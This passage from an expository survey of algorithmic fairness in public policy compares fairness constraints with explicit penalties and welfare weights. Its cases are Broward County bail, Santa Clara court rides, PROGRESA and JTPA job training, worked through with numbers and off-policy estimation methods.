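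A constraint commits a court to the trade-off *k*, even though the court never has to write *k* down. *k* also depends on the population, so it rises if the two groups' risks move further apart, even when the wording of the constraint stays the same. The selection ratios of the 1970s similarly implied a different bonus for each pool of applicants. A court that instead states its own weight λ for the gap will close the gap completely if λ is at least *k*, and only partly if λ is lower.

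Someone who thinks equal detention rates are a matter of right will object that rights should not be traded off against other goals. That position is coherent, and a constraint expresses it better than a penalty does. But people who hold it should still want to know *k*, because the additional crimes have victims, some of whom may belong to the group the constraint is meant to protect.

### The bill in Broward County

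To estimate the loss from the fairness constraint, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's records on 3,377 black and white defendants. They included only people who were arrested for a violent crime within two years or who spent two years free without such an arrest. Outcomes are therefore missing for those who stayed in jail, a problem central to the later case of bail in New York City. They fitted a new risk model without race and found that adding race did not improve it.

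Every rule in the comparison detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk, so any change in crime comes from who is detained, not how many. The researchers set the thresholds on 70% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. A single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The next table shows the effect of each constraint.

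| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. With 1,013 people in jail, or 30% of the sample, equal detention rates would mean jailing about 172 low-risk people and releasing the same number of riskier people.

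Each swap also seems to add more crime as the court makes more of them. Crime rises by 0.4 points for each point of low-risk detainees in the last row and by 0.53 in the first. The formula predicts this pattern for any one constraint. The first people the court swaps have nearly the same risk, so exchanging them adds almost no crime, and the difference in risk grows as the thresholds move apart.

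Another advantage of a single threshold, according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, is that it holds everyone to the same standard. Under race-specific thresholds, a court could release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one, and US courts would probably apply their most demanding constitutional test to such a policy. But they also show that a single threshold does not guarantee fair treatment. Suppose 20% of each race would reoffend and the threshold for detention is 30%. An official who wants to release every white defendant can ignore their individual records and score them all at 20%, while sorting black defendants into scores of 10%, 20% and 40%. The scores are correct as probabilities for both groups, but the black defendants who score 40% are jailed and every white defendant is released.

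### What the utility leaves out

The 9% figure depends on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If police watch black neighborhoods more closely, the data will understate the risk that white defendants pose, and the estimated increase in crime from equal detention will be too high. For example, the swap between a black defendant at 20% and a white defendant at 10% adds 0.07 expected crimes instead of 0.10 if the white defendant's true risk is 13%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the problem is smaller for violent crime than for minor offenses. They cite Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who note that the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses is consistent with reports from victims and from offenders themselves.

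The simplifications in the utility also matter here. The utility leaves out long-run effects, such as later crime that becomes more likely when someone loses a job because they were jailed. It also assigns the same *c* to every detention, although detaining the only caretaker of small children does more harm than detaining someone who lives alone.

A deeper objection is that the utility is the court's. It can include a defendant's losses only as part of the average cost *c*, which does not show which group bears them. The constraint then has to represent everything defendants have at stake, without stating what that is.

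### Separate utilities for the court and the defendant

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, respond to this kind of objection by giving the people affected by a decision their own utility. The designer specifies how good or bad each combination of decision and outcome is for the person, which groups to compare, which members of those groups have an equal claim to be treated well, and what distribution between groups would be just. The usual fairness measures are special cases of this approach, each based on a different set of choices.

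| Measure | Whose results it compares | What counts as good or bad for them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | all defendants | whether the court detains them |
| Equal false positive rates | those who would not commit a violent crime | whether the court detains them |
| Equal reliability of the high-risk label | those whom the court detains | whether the detention was a mistake |

All three assume that a given result matters equally to members of both groups, and that justice means equality. The last measure, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, is weak because it compares only people in jail. A court could detain half of one group and hardly anyone in the other and still pass.

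A designer could pursue a pattern of justice other than equality, such as making the worse-off group as well off as possible, giving that group's results extra weight, or guaranteeing every group a minimum. The first option would change little in Broward County. If the court must detain 30% of defendants and every detention is equally bad, it helps the worse-off group most by lowering that group's detention rate until the two groups' rates are equal, which the equality constraint already requires.

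The choice matters more when a decision helps some people and harms others. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that has severe side effects for some patients. Over the next year, a patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years without treatment, none if the drug works without side effects, and 0.8 with side effects. The drug is therefore worth taking only for patients with at least an even chance of avoiding side effects. The hospital already uses that rule, and fewer minority patients qualify. To equalize treatment rates, it would have to give the drug to minority patients whom it harms on average and withhold it from majority patients whom it would help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues raise the same objection to equal screening rates for diabetes, which harm some patients in every group.

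A loan that is good for the applicant can be bad for the bank. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) assigns an applicant a utility of 10 for a loan they repay, −5 for one they default on, and −1 for being refused one they would have repaid. Any other refusal counts as 0. With those values, a loan is good for any applicant with more than about a 31% chance of repaying. A bank that earns 10% interest and loses the whole loan on a default needs a chance of about 91%. Using German credit records, the researchers tested about 41,000 combinations of thresholds for men and women, and measured fairness by the average benefit to creditworthy applicants of whichever sex did worse. Most of the rules on the resulting trade-off frontier would lose the bank money. A few were profitable and served both sexes well,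 but the researchers say their framework has no principled way to choose among them.

Wilms and Heitz prove that group thresholds remain the best design for a wide range of these utilities and patterns of justice, including when the designer wants to close a gap only partway. But the best rule can be an unwelcome one. In one of their examples, a treatment is worth 1 to patients with the disease and −1 to patients without it, and the aim is to shrink the difference in average benefit between two groups. At first the best rule stops treating some patients in the worse-off group whom the treatment would probably harm. It also treats more and more of the better-off group, including people who almost certainly do not have the disease. Once it treats everyone in that group, it shrinks the difference further by no longer treating the patients there who are most likely to be ill. Baumann, Hannák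 and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, find that requiring equally reliable labels can have a similar effect. For a court, that would mean detaining the least risky members of one group and releasing the riskiest.

Using separate utilities therefore answers part of the objection. The designer has to state what defendants stand to lose, and can see when equality hurts the people it was supposed to help. But someone still has to choose *k*, which sets how much the defendants' side weighs against the court's.

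### Four programs with almost no loss

The loss of accuracy from a fairness requirement in Broward County may not be typical. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which an organization can help only a limited number of cases. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

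| Setting | Cases selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 properties likely to have a serious violation | richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | 10,000 students likely to leave school | students who are old for their grade, and others |
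| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 requests likely to go unfunded | schools with more and less poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem. They measured fairness by recall, the share of cases with the problem that the program reaches, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. Without adjustment, recall was at least 50% higher for one group than for the other in every setting, and the gap reached 250% among the Salvadoran students.

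Rodolfa and colleagues again used a separate threshold for each group. They trained models on past data, used the next cohort to find thresholds that equalized recall while keeping the list the same length, and tested those thresholds on a later cohort. They repeated this over five to ten cohorts in each setting. Recall became much more equal, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. The changes in precision were statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p*-values from 0.47 to 0.84), but a test on so few cohorts could easily miss a small loss, so the one-point limit is more informative. In a first experiment on the jail data, they adjusted every model they had trained and found an average change in precision of −0.06 percentage points.

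### Why both findings can hold

Part of the contrast comes from the units. The Broward study reports a percentage increase in crimes by released defendants, while Rodolfa and colleagues report percentage points of precision. ProPublica's records on violent crime contain 652 reoffenders. A court that chose detainees at random would release 70% of these reoffenders, or about 456, and a 9% increase on that number is 41. If 41 fewer of the 1,013 detainees were reoffenders, precision would fall by about four points. The actual model does better than chance, so the true loss must be smaller, perhaps two or three points. That is still larger than the loss in any of the four programs, but the difference is much smaller than "9%" and "negligible" suggest. Losing even one point of precision can matter a good deal, since a list of 10,000 students would then include 100 fewer of the children who were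 going to drop out.

The two studies also equalize different things. Equal recall lets a program select twice as many people from a group with twice the need, whereas equal detention rates require a court to ignore such differences. The court therefore usually has to make more swaps. Equal false positive rates are more like equal recall, but they too raise violent crime in Broward County, by an estimated 7%.

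Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists also help. When a program can reach only the very top of its ranking, people just above and just below the threshold are very likely to have the problem, so a small shift in the thresholds moves many true cases from one group to the other. The Salvadoran program selects about 3% of students, whereas the Broward rules detain 30% of defendants, including people with much lower risks. This is still a conjecture. When the researchers varied the length of the list in the jail program, precision stayed essentially the same at every length they tried.

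They also expect larger losses where the available records predict the outcome much less well for one group than for another. The program would then have to go far down that group's list to find enough true cases, and would select many false ones too. Before committing to a constraint, an agency can check for this by comparing the last person it would select from each group. If their chances of having the problem are nearly the same, requiring equality loses little. In the Broward illustration, those chances were 20% and 10%.

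## Rides to court in Santa Clara County: writing equal spending into the objective

A fairness constraint implies how much to give up to close a gap, but nobody has to state that amount. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) instead start by asking people how much they would give up for a smaller gap, then look for the policy that best fits the answer. Their example is a public defender's office that can pay for some of its clients' rides to court. Some clients miss court because they have no way to get there, and they may then face an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail. The ride program is hypothetical, but the client records are real and come from Santa Clara County, California.

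### Appearances per dollar

The obvious rule is to spend money where it buys the most court appearances. The office estimates how much a ride would raise each client's chance of appearing, divides that increase by the cost of the ride, and funds rides from the highest ratio down until the money runs out. At $5 per mile each way, a ride costs $20 for a client two miles from the courthouse and $80 for a client eight miles away. Suppose the nearer client has a 70% chance of appearing without a ride and is certain to appear with one. The gain is 0.3 appearances for $20, or 0.015 per dollar. The gain for the farther client is at most one appearance for $80, or 0.0125 per dollar, even if that client is certain to miss court without a ride and certain to appear with one.

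Vietnamese residents, one of the county's largest ethnic minorities, tend to live farther from the main courthouse than White residents. Using records of 65,193 court dates from 2017 to 2023, the researchers fitted a model of whether clients appear in court to the first four years and applied the rule to later clients. On an annual budget of $50,000, the rule would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, counting those who get no ride. In an earlier version of *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference, with $7.40 spent per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, using 22,283 cases and a budget of about $80,000.

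Both pairs of figures are based on the optimistic assumption that everyone who gets a ride appears in court. The earlier version cites research suggesting that rides offered without targeting may not raise attendance at all. The assumption also affects who comes first on the list, because it makes the gain largest for the clients least likely to appear. Some of them may miss court for reasons that a ride does not fix.

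### A charge for unequal spending

An office that dislikes this difference could require equal spending on each group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prefer to subtract a charge for the difference from the value of the policy:

*U*(*π*) = E[*r*(*X*, *π*(*X*), *Y*)] − Σ *λ*(*g*) × |*C*(*g*) − *C*|.

The policy *π* gives a client with features *X* an action *π*(*X*), such as a ride or no ride, and *Y* is whether the client then appears in court. The function *r* measures how good that combination of action and outcome is. In the second term, *C*(*g*) is average spending per client in group *g*, *C* is average spending per client overall, and *λ*(*g*) is the weight on the difference between the two. Separately, *C* may not exceed a fixed budget *b*.

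In the simplest case, *r* is 1 if the client appears and 0 otherwise. An office could also count a ride as a benefit in itself, or place more value on helping clients who often encounter the police, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. It could also replace spending in the second term with another measure, such as the share of clients who get a ride. This choice matters because if rides cost twice as much for one group, equal spending per client gives that group half as many rides per client.

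For a choice between a ride and nothing, the 2021 version proves that the best policy sets a threshold for each group on the gain per dollar. With two groups, the thresholds follow from the same kind of calculation as the detention thresholds in Broward County. Let A be the group with lower average spending and B the other, let *m* and *n* be their shares of all clients, and let both have the same weight *λ*. The two departures from the average then add up to the difference between the groups, so the charge is *λ* times that difference. As long as some difference remains, the office should offer a ride when the gain per dollar exceeds

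group A: *μ* − *λ*/*m*

group B: *μ* + *λ*/*n*,

where *μ* takes whatever value uses up the budget.

Suppose there are 1,000 clients, half in each group, with *λ* = 0.001 and *μ* = 0.012. The thresholds are 0.010 for A and 0.014 for B. Moving $1,000 from the last clients selected in B to the next in line in A loses about 14 appearances and gains about 10. It also raises average spending in A by $2 and lowers it in B by $2, narrowing the difference by $4. The office values each dollar of narrowing at one appearance per 1,000 clients, so the $4 is worth four appearances, which offsets the net loss of about four.

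An office with no spending charge would choose the same thresholds if it counted an appearance by a client in A as worth 1.4 appearances by clients in B. In the Santa Clara example, the rule that spends $6.86 on one group and $4.54 on the other values every appearance equally, so an office that spends more on Vietnamese clients than that rule does is acting as if their appearances counted for more. It may have a good reason, but it cannot defend equal spending by saying that it values all appearances equally.

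The law may rule out such thresholds, as it does in college admissions, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest using geography or income instead. Geography seems the better fit here because the cost of a ride depends largely on distance. A penalty for unequal spending across neighborhoods would address those cost differences directly.

### Finding the best policy

Ranking clients by gain per dollar can fail when the office offers more than one kind of help. The 2021 version has an example that fits a choice between a $10 ride and a $1 transit voucher, with a budget of $1 per client. One client in ten has a 10% chance of appearing in court without help, 30% with a voucher and 60% with a ride. For everyone else, the chances are 10%, 12% and 20%. The voucher has the higher gain per dollar for both types of client. But giving everyone a voucher produces an appearance rate of 13.8%, compared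 with 15% from spending the whole budget on rides for the first type.

The researchers handle such cases by writing the policy as a table of probabilities, with one entry for each combination of client type and action. Expected appearances, total spending and each group's average spending are weighted sums of those entries. Maximizing one weighted sum while keeping others within limits is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

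The penalty contains an absolute value, so it is not a weighted sum, but a standard method rewrites it as one. The researchers give each group an extra variable *w*, require the group's departure from average spending to lie between −*w* and *w*, and subtract *λw* from the objective. Because a larger *w* only lowers the objective, the solver picks the smallest *w* allowed, which is the size of the departure. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five actions, the calculation takes one or two seconds.

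This convenience limits the form of the objective. Someone who thinks large gaps are disproportionately bad might want to square each departure, but that makes the problem harder to solve. The 2021 version proves that finding the best policy for arbitrary utilities is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Learning while the program runs

A new program has no records to use in estimating the effect of a ride. The usual remedy is a fixed randomized trial, which assigns help by chance throughout. An adaptive trial instead updates its estimates after each client and solves the linear program again. It still has to try actions that look worse, in case the early results were misleading.

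Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. The ε-greedy method usually follows the policy that currently looks best but sometimes picks an action at random. Thompson sampling draws one set of effects at random from those that remain plausible and acts as if that set were true. The upper confidence bound method uses an optimistic estimate for every action, so it tends to try actions about which little is known.

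The researchers tested these methods only in simulations. They ran 2,000, each with 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients, a budget of $5,000, and a choice of a ride, a voucher or nothing. They measured regret, which is how far the results fell short of what an office could have achieved if it already knew every client's chances. Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method had much less regret than the fixed trial, and at any given point they had also learned a better policy for future clients. The fixed trial eventually learned a nearly ideal policy, but the clients in it did much worse than they could have. Stopping the randomization early reduced this harm but produced a worse policy. However, researchers can more easily use data from a fixed trial to test hypotheses afterwards.

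The charge also reduced the spending gap during the trial, but most of it remained. The paper gives the weight as 0.0006 in its text and 0.004 in a table of results. According to that table, the upper confidence bound method spent $2.21 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average, compared with $3.36 less when the weight was zero.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues derive upper limits on the number of clients a trial needs to find a nearly optimal policy, and these limits are the same with and without the penalty for unequal spending. The office knows what each ride costs, so it can calculate the spending gap for any policy without waiting for results. This reasoning would not apply to a penalty for unequal appearance rates, which depend on the effects that the trial is supposed to measure.

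The simulated clients differ from the real ones in ways that make a conflict between the two goals more likely. According to the appendix of the 2021 version, about 90% of the county's clients appear in court. The researchers lowered this to about 51%, partly to match rates elsewhere and partly to leave more room for rides to improve attendance. They also raised the rate for Vietnamese clients to 71%, which magnified the trade-off. In this simulated population, equal spending shifts money toward the group that needs rides less. A simulated ride raises a 50% chance of appearing to 98%. The simulation also reveals each outcome before the next client arrives, whereas a real office might book rides weeks ahead.

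### Asking people for the weight

All of these methods need a value for *λ*. To see what people would choose, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 297 US adults about an imaginary jurisdiction with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients. Each client has a 75% chance of appearing without help, and Black clients live farther from court on average. Respondents saw five ways to divide a $50,000 budget and the number of appearances each would produce. The vast majority were willing to give up some appearances to spend more on Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans each chose roughly equal spending, but opinions varied widely within each party.

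Such answers are hard to turn into a weight. A respondent who picks equal spending reveals only a minimum for *λ*, because any higher weight would also close the gap. In the survey for the 2021 version, some of the 136 respondents wanted Black clients to receive more than an equal share of the rides. No weight can represent that preference, because the penalty is zero at equality and rises on both sides. The objective would need a separate target for each group, an extension that the 2021 version mentions.

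A series of choices between two options gives more precise answers. Suppose an office with 1,000 clients asks a board member whether narrowing the spending gap by $1 is worth losing four appearances. If the member says yes, their *λ* is at least 0.004, and the next question can be about six appearances. If *λ* lies between 0 and 0.008, five such questions narrow it to a range of 0.00025. Gaurush Hiranandani, Harikrishna Narasimhan and Oluwasanmi Koyejo developed a general method of this kind in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020). It recovers the weights a person puts on different errors and on gaps between groups, using only their choices between pairs of results. The method tolerates some inconsistent answers but assumes the person's preferences have a particular mathematical form.

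It also matters who answers and what they know. The 297 respondents resembled the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity, but the researchers did not select them for experience with the courts. Hertweck and colleagues want both decision-makers and the people affected to state their values. They leave the question of how strongly to pursue fairness until last, because people find it hard to weigh two goals before knowing how much the goals conflict. The court survey did show respondents this conflict, although for an invented population.

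### Inferring the weights from past decisions

An institution's decisions also reveal something about its values. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) infers welfare weights from the way a program ranks people. Suppose a program gives two households the same priority, although a cash payment would help the first twice as much as the second. That ranking makes sense if a gain to the second household counts twice as much as an equal gain to the first. But if the program ranks the first household higher, the reason may only be that the first would benefit more. The inference therefore requires an estimate of how much each household gains.

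They study PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month on average. Nearly all enrolled households met its conditions on school attendance and doctor's visits. The government ranked households by a poverty score and introduced the program in stages. It randomly chose 320 villages to start in 1998, while another 186 waited until 2000. The researchers compared the two groups of villages to estimate how the program's effects on consumption, children's sick days and missed school days varied with household characteristics.

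They then modeled a household's priority as

priority = *w* × (*α* + *β*₁ × change in log consumption + *β*₂ × change in sick days + *β*₃ × change in missed school days) + error.

The welfare weight *w* depends on income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the head of household. The constant *α* is the value of making the payment regardless of its measured effects, and each *β* is the value of an effect. Björkegren and colleagues modeled the ranking as a series of picks from the top, one household at a time. If *v* is a household's priority before the error is added, the chance that it is picked next is exp(*v*) divided by the sum of exp(*v*) over all the households still unranked. They chose the weights that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

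The model needs some characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but not its welfare weight. Otherwise the welfare weights alone could account for the whole ranking. The researchers use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, assuming that officials would not value a household more or less because of them.

The next table compares the results with the preferences of Mexican residents the researchers surveyed in 2023. The figures are on a log scale, so 0.10 means about 10% more and −0.73 means about half as much.

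| Household characteristic | Effect on priority | Implied welfare weight | Residents' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Each additional member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.07 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than others, but they also gained more from the payments. After accounting for this, the researchers found that a gain to an indigenous household counted only about 84% as much as the same gain to another household. Equal welfare weights would have given indigenous households far more priority, 1.99 on the same scale instead of 0.61.

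It is less certain that the program undervalued indigenous households than that larger benefits explain much of their priority. Measuring consumption in logs makes a 10% increase count the same for every household, so an extra peso counts for more in a poor one. When Björkegren and colleagues counted pesos equally instead, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, though it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than we would infer from the ranking alone. Choosing between logs and pesos requires a judgment about how much more a poor household needs the money, which we can't determine from the ranking data.

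The estimates also describe what would justify the ranking, which may not be what officials intended. Officials built the score to predict which households were poor, before anyone had measured who benefited most. They may have had different beliefs about the benefits, or not thought about them at all. The estimates can also mislead if the model omits a relevant characteristic. For example, if a racially biased agency ranks people and the analyst leaves out race, the bias may show up as a preference about income.

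For these reasons, an agency should decide whether it agrees with inferred weights before copying them into a new objective. The weights are more useful for checking a policy against what people say they want. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), by the same researchers, suggests that a local organization could check a proposed policy this way and bring the results to a public hearing. In Mexico, residents placed slightly more weight on indigenous households (0.07), and a revised score from 2003 implied a similar weight (0.06). Using the residents' preferences in place of the original score would have changed average outcomes only a little, raising consumption by about 1.4% and reducing children's sick days from 0.645 to 0.634 a month.

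### When the utility is itself unfair

People can state a utility clearly and optimize it correctly, and still discriminate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, give the example of a firm that wants to maximize its number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours they work. Employees who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the firm has a reason to guess from applications who will take leave and reject those people. Removing gender and age from the applications would not remove this incentive, since the firm may still be able to guess from other details.

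Their test begins with the features that a decision-maker could legitimately use, which they call essential features. A utility is unfair if a decision-maker who already knows these features could achieve a higher expected utility by also learning the protected attribute. For the firm, quality of work is essential and parental leave is protected. The firm's utility fails the test because knowing about leave would still help a firm that already knew the quality of an applicant's work.

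Jørgensen and colleagues fix it by subtracting from each person's hours the average for people with the same leave status, so the firm no longer gains by guessing. If people who take leave average 1,200 hours a year, one who works 1,250 counts as 50 hours above average. But the adjusted hours average zero in each group, so a firm that took them literally would expect no benefit from hiring anybody, however good, unless better workers also work longer hours. Adding the overall average back to everyone's hours avoids this problem and still leaves the firm with no reason to guess.

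The definition covers utilities that depend on one person's decision and outcome, but its reasoning extends to the rides. Suppose the office considers it legitimate to take into account what a ride costs and how much it raises a client's chance of appearing in court. If the office knows both for every client, knowing ethnicity doesn't help it maximize appearances, so that objective passes the test. The objective that also penalizes unequal spending fails, because the office can do better on it by knowing who is Vietnamese. But suppose the office thinks that distance should not count against a client, perhaps because segregated housing explains where people live. Then the cost of a ride is no longer a legitimate consideration, and because ethnicity helps predict that cost, the objective that only maximizes appearances fails too.

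## Job training: a welfare measure that favours the worse off, estimated from data

The public defender's objective compared average spending across ethnic groups, and the welfare weights inferred from PROGRESA depended on traits such as education. A policymaker may instead want to help whoever ends up poor, regardless of group. *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) shows how to choose a decision rule with that aim, and applies the method to the National JTPA Study, an experiment that tested job training for disadvantaged adults under the US Job Training Partnership Act.

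### Weighting incomes by rank

Their objective is rank-dependent welfare, an average of incomes in which each person's weight depends on their place in the income ranking:

*W* = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*τ*) *ω*(*τ*) d*τ*.

Here *τ* is a person's rank, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, *Q*(*τ*) is the income at that rank, and *ω*(*τ*) is its weight. If every weight is 1, *W* is mean income. A common alternative is *ω*(*τ*) = 2(1 − *τ*), which falls from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. Economists call the result Gini welfare because it equals mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal.

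Suppose one policy leaves two people with incomes of 10 and 40, and another leaves them with 18 and 28. The first has the higher mean, 25 against 23. But Gini welfare gives the poorer person 3/4 of the total weight, because they make up the bottom half of the ranking, and the richer person 1/4. It is therefore higher under the second policy, at 13.5 + 7 = 20.5, than under the first, at 7.5 + 10 = 17.5.

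Gini welfare also equals the expected income of the poorer of two people drawn at random, when the same person can be drawn twice. Kitagawa and Tetenov also use a more inequality-averse version, which equals the expected income of the poorest of five people drawn this way. In the example, that version would give the poorer person 31/32 of the weight.

No weight is negative, so raising one person's income without changing anyone else's never lowers welfare. This isn't guaranteed under a penalty on the gap between groups, as Wilms and Heitz's treatment example showed.

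### Who gets a place

The JTPA experiment randomised which applicants could receive training, help with job searches and other services over 18 months. Two thirds of the 9,223 adults in Kitagawa and Tetenov's sample got the offer. The researchers measured earnings over the next 30 months and looked for the best rule based only on years of education and earnings in the year before the program. They left out race, sex and age because using them would often be illegal or socially unacceptable.

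The next table shows the results for rules that take a weighted sum of the two inputs and offer training when it is above a threshold. Each welfare figure is the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the distribution of incomes under the rule.

| Rule | Share offered training | Average earnings | Gini welfare | More inequality-averse welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train no one | 0% | $15,311 | $6,769 | $1,561 |
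| Train everyone | 100% | $16,487 | $7,423 | $1,786 |
| Highest average earnings | 96% | $16,670 | $7,528 | $1,820 |
| Highest Gini welfare | 78% | $16,489 | $7,537 | $1,839 |
| Highest inequality-averse welfare | 51% | $16,154 | $7,405 | $1,852 |

The more a measure favors low incomes, the fewer people get training under its best rule. Under the Gini rule, training goes mainly to applicants who earned the least before the program, and the last rule limits it to an even smaller group. Choosing the Gini rule means giving up $181 of average earnings, or about 1%, and choosing the last rule means giving up $516, or about 3%.

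Compared with the rule for average earnings, the Gini rule mainly benefits the middle of the income distribution rather than the very poorest. Kitagawa and Tetenov compared the two income distributions for a simpler type of rule, with a separate cut-off for each input. The Gini rule produced higher incomes between roughly the 40th and 80th percentiles, and the rule for average earnings produced higher incomes above that. A dollar at the 60th percentile has four times the Gini weight of a dollar at the 90th, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two rules.

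For the rules in the table, though, choosing the Gini rule raises Gini welfare by only $9. The rule with the highest average earnings also stays optimal under a mild aversion to inequality. The cost of training could matter more, because the figures count only earnings and the Gini rule trains 18% fewer of all applicants than the rule for average earnings. If a training place costs more than about $1,000, the Gini rule gives a higher average income after costs.

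The results also depend on the population in which inequality is measured. Everyone in the study was economically disadvantaged, and the calculation ranks them only against each other. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that a government would more likely care about inequality in the whole population. If all the applicants were in the poorest tenth of that population, their weights would range only from 1.8 to 2, and the Gini rule would be close to the rule for average earnings.

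Researchers disagree about how much inequality aversion matters in these data. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, maximize the average income of the worst-off people, such as the bottom 25%. They find that maximizing the average for the bottom 80%, or for everyone, can cause substantial losses for the bottom quarter. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that the rule with the best average result is, for practical purposes, also the best for a planner who puts extra weight on bad outcomes. It estimates that most people did not benefit from training, and that the gains were small compared with existing differences in earnings and only weakly related to them. If so, no feasible rule could do much for people at the bottom of the distribution. The two papers use different objectives and models, so both may be right, but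 the $9 difference in the table fits the second finding better.

### Estimating a rule's value without trying it

Nobody ran any of the last three rules in the table. Analysts can still estimate what a rule would have achieved from the people who happened to get the decision it would have given them. These people may not be typical of all applicants, so the analyst weights each by the inverse of their chance of getting that decision. This is inverse probability weighting:

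*V* = (1/*n*) Σ (*M*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) *Y*ᵢ.

The sum runs over all *n* people. *Y*ᵢ is person *i*'s income, and *M*ᵢ is 1 if the decision they received is the one the rule would make, and 0 otherwise. *p*ᵢ is the probability that someone with person *i*'s recorded features received the same decision as person *i*. In the JTPA experiment, *p*ᵢ was 2/3 for people offered training and 1/3 for the rest, so the weights 1/*p*ᵢ are 1.5 and 3.

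Take eight applicants, four with a high school diploma and four without, and a rule that trains only those without. In the records, one of the four without a diploma received training and went on to earn $16,000. Two of the four with a diploma received none and earned $20,000 and $24,000. A simple average of these three incomes is $20,000, but it overrepresents people with diplomas. Inverse weighting gives, in thousands,

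(16/0.25 + 20/0.5 + 24/0.5)/8 = 19.

Another approach is to fit a model that predicts income under each decision and average its predictions, which Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, call the direct method. The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the prediction *m*ᵢ for the decision the rule would make and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors of the people whose actual decision matched:

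*V* = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*ᵢ + (*M*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)].

Its name comes from the fact that it needs only one of its two ingredients to be right. Suppose the true value of the rule is 19, but the analyst's model predicts 14 instead of 16 for trained people without diplomas. Or suppose the analyst thinks that half of them received training, when the true probability is a quarter. The estimates are then:

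| What the analyst gets wrong | Direct method | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Probabilities | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Both | 18 | 15 | 18.5 |

All of these methods assume that nothing missing from the records causes confounding. If caseworkers had picked the most motivated applicant without a diploma for training, that person's $16,000 would overstate what the other three would have earned if trained. The doubly robust estimator would not fix this, because both of its ingredients would be wrong. The methods also assume overlap, meaning that people with every combination of recorded features had some chance of each decision. If nobody without a diploma had received training, the records would contain no evidence about its effect on them. If their chance of training had been 1 in 100, each trained person would represent 100 people.

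The JTPA experiment assigned offers at random, which satisfied both assumptions. With observational data, an analyst can check overlap but cannot confirm from the records alone that they include every confounder. The formulas also require a recorded outcome for everyone whose actual decision matched the rule's, and the bail records in the next section do not meet this requirement.

### Why a whole distribution is harder to estimate

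For Gini welfare, the analyst has to estimate the share of people who would earn more than each income level, square that share, and add up the squares over all levels. In the example, the weighted records put half of the people at $16,000, a quarter at $20,000 and a quarter at $24,000. Everyone earns at least 16, half earn more than 16, and a quarter earn more than 20, so Gini welfare in thousands is

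16 × 1² + 4 × (1/2)² + 4 × (1/4)² = 17.25.

This calculation treats the four people without diplomas as if each would earn exactly $16,000, because only one trained person represents them. This does not bias the mean, since the errors cancel out on average. But errors in a squared share do not cancel out, so sparse data tend to make the distribution look more equal than it is. A doubly robust version also has to predict a range of possible incomes for each person and decision, while the version for the mean needs only an average.

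Choosing the best rule is also harder under Gini welfare, because the right decision for one type of applicant can depend on everyone else's income. To maximize the mean, a program can consider each type separately and train those whose average earnings would rise. Suppose training would change the incomes of two similar people from 20 and 20 to 10 and 36. In a population of four where the other two people earn 50 each, Gini welfare rises by about 0.6. If the other two earn 5 each, it falls by about 0.9, because the two applicants are the richest and the higher of their incomes gets little weight.

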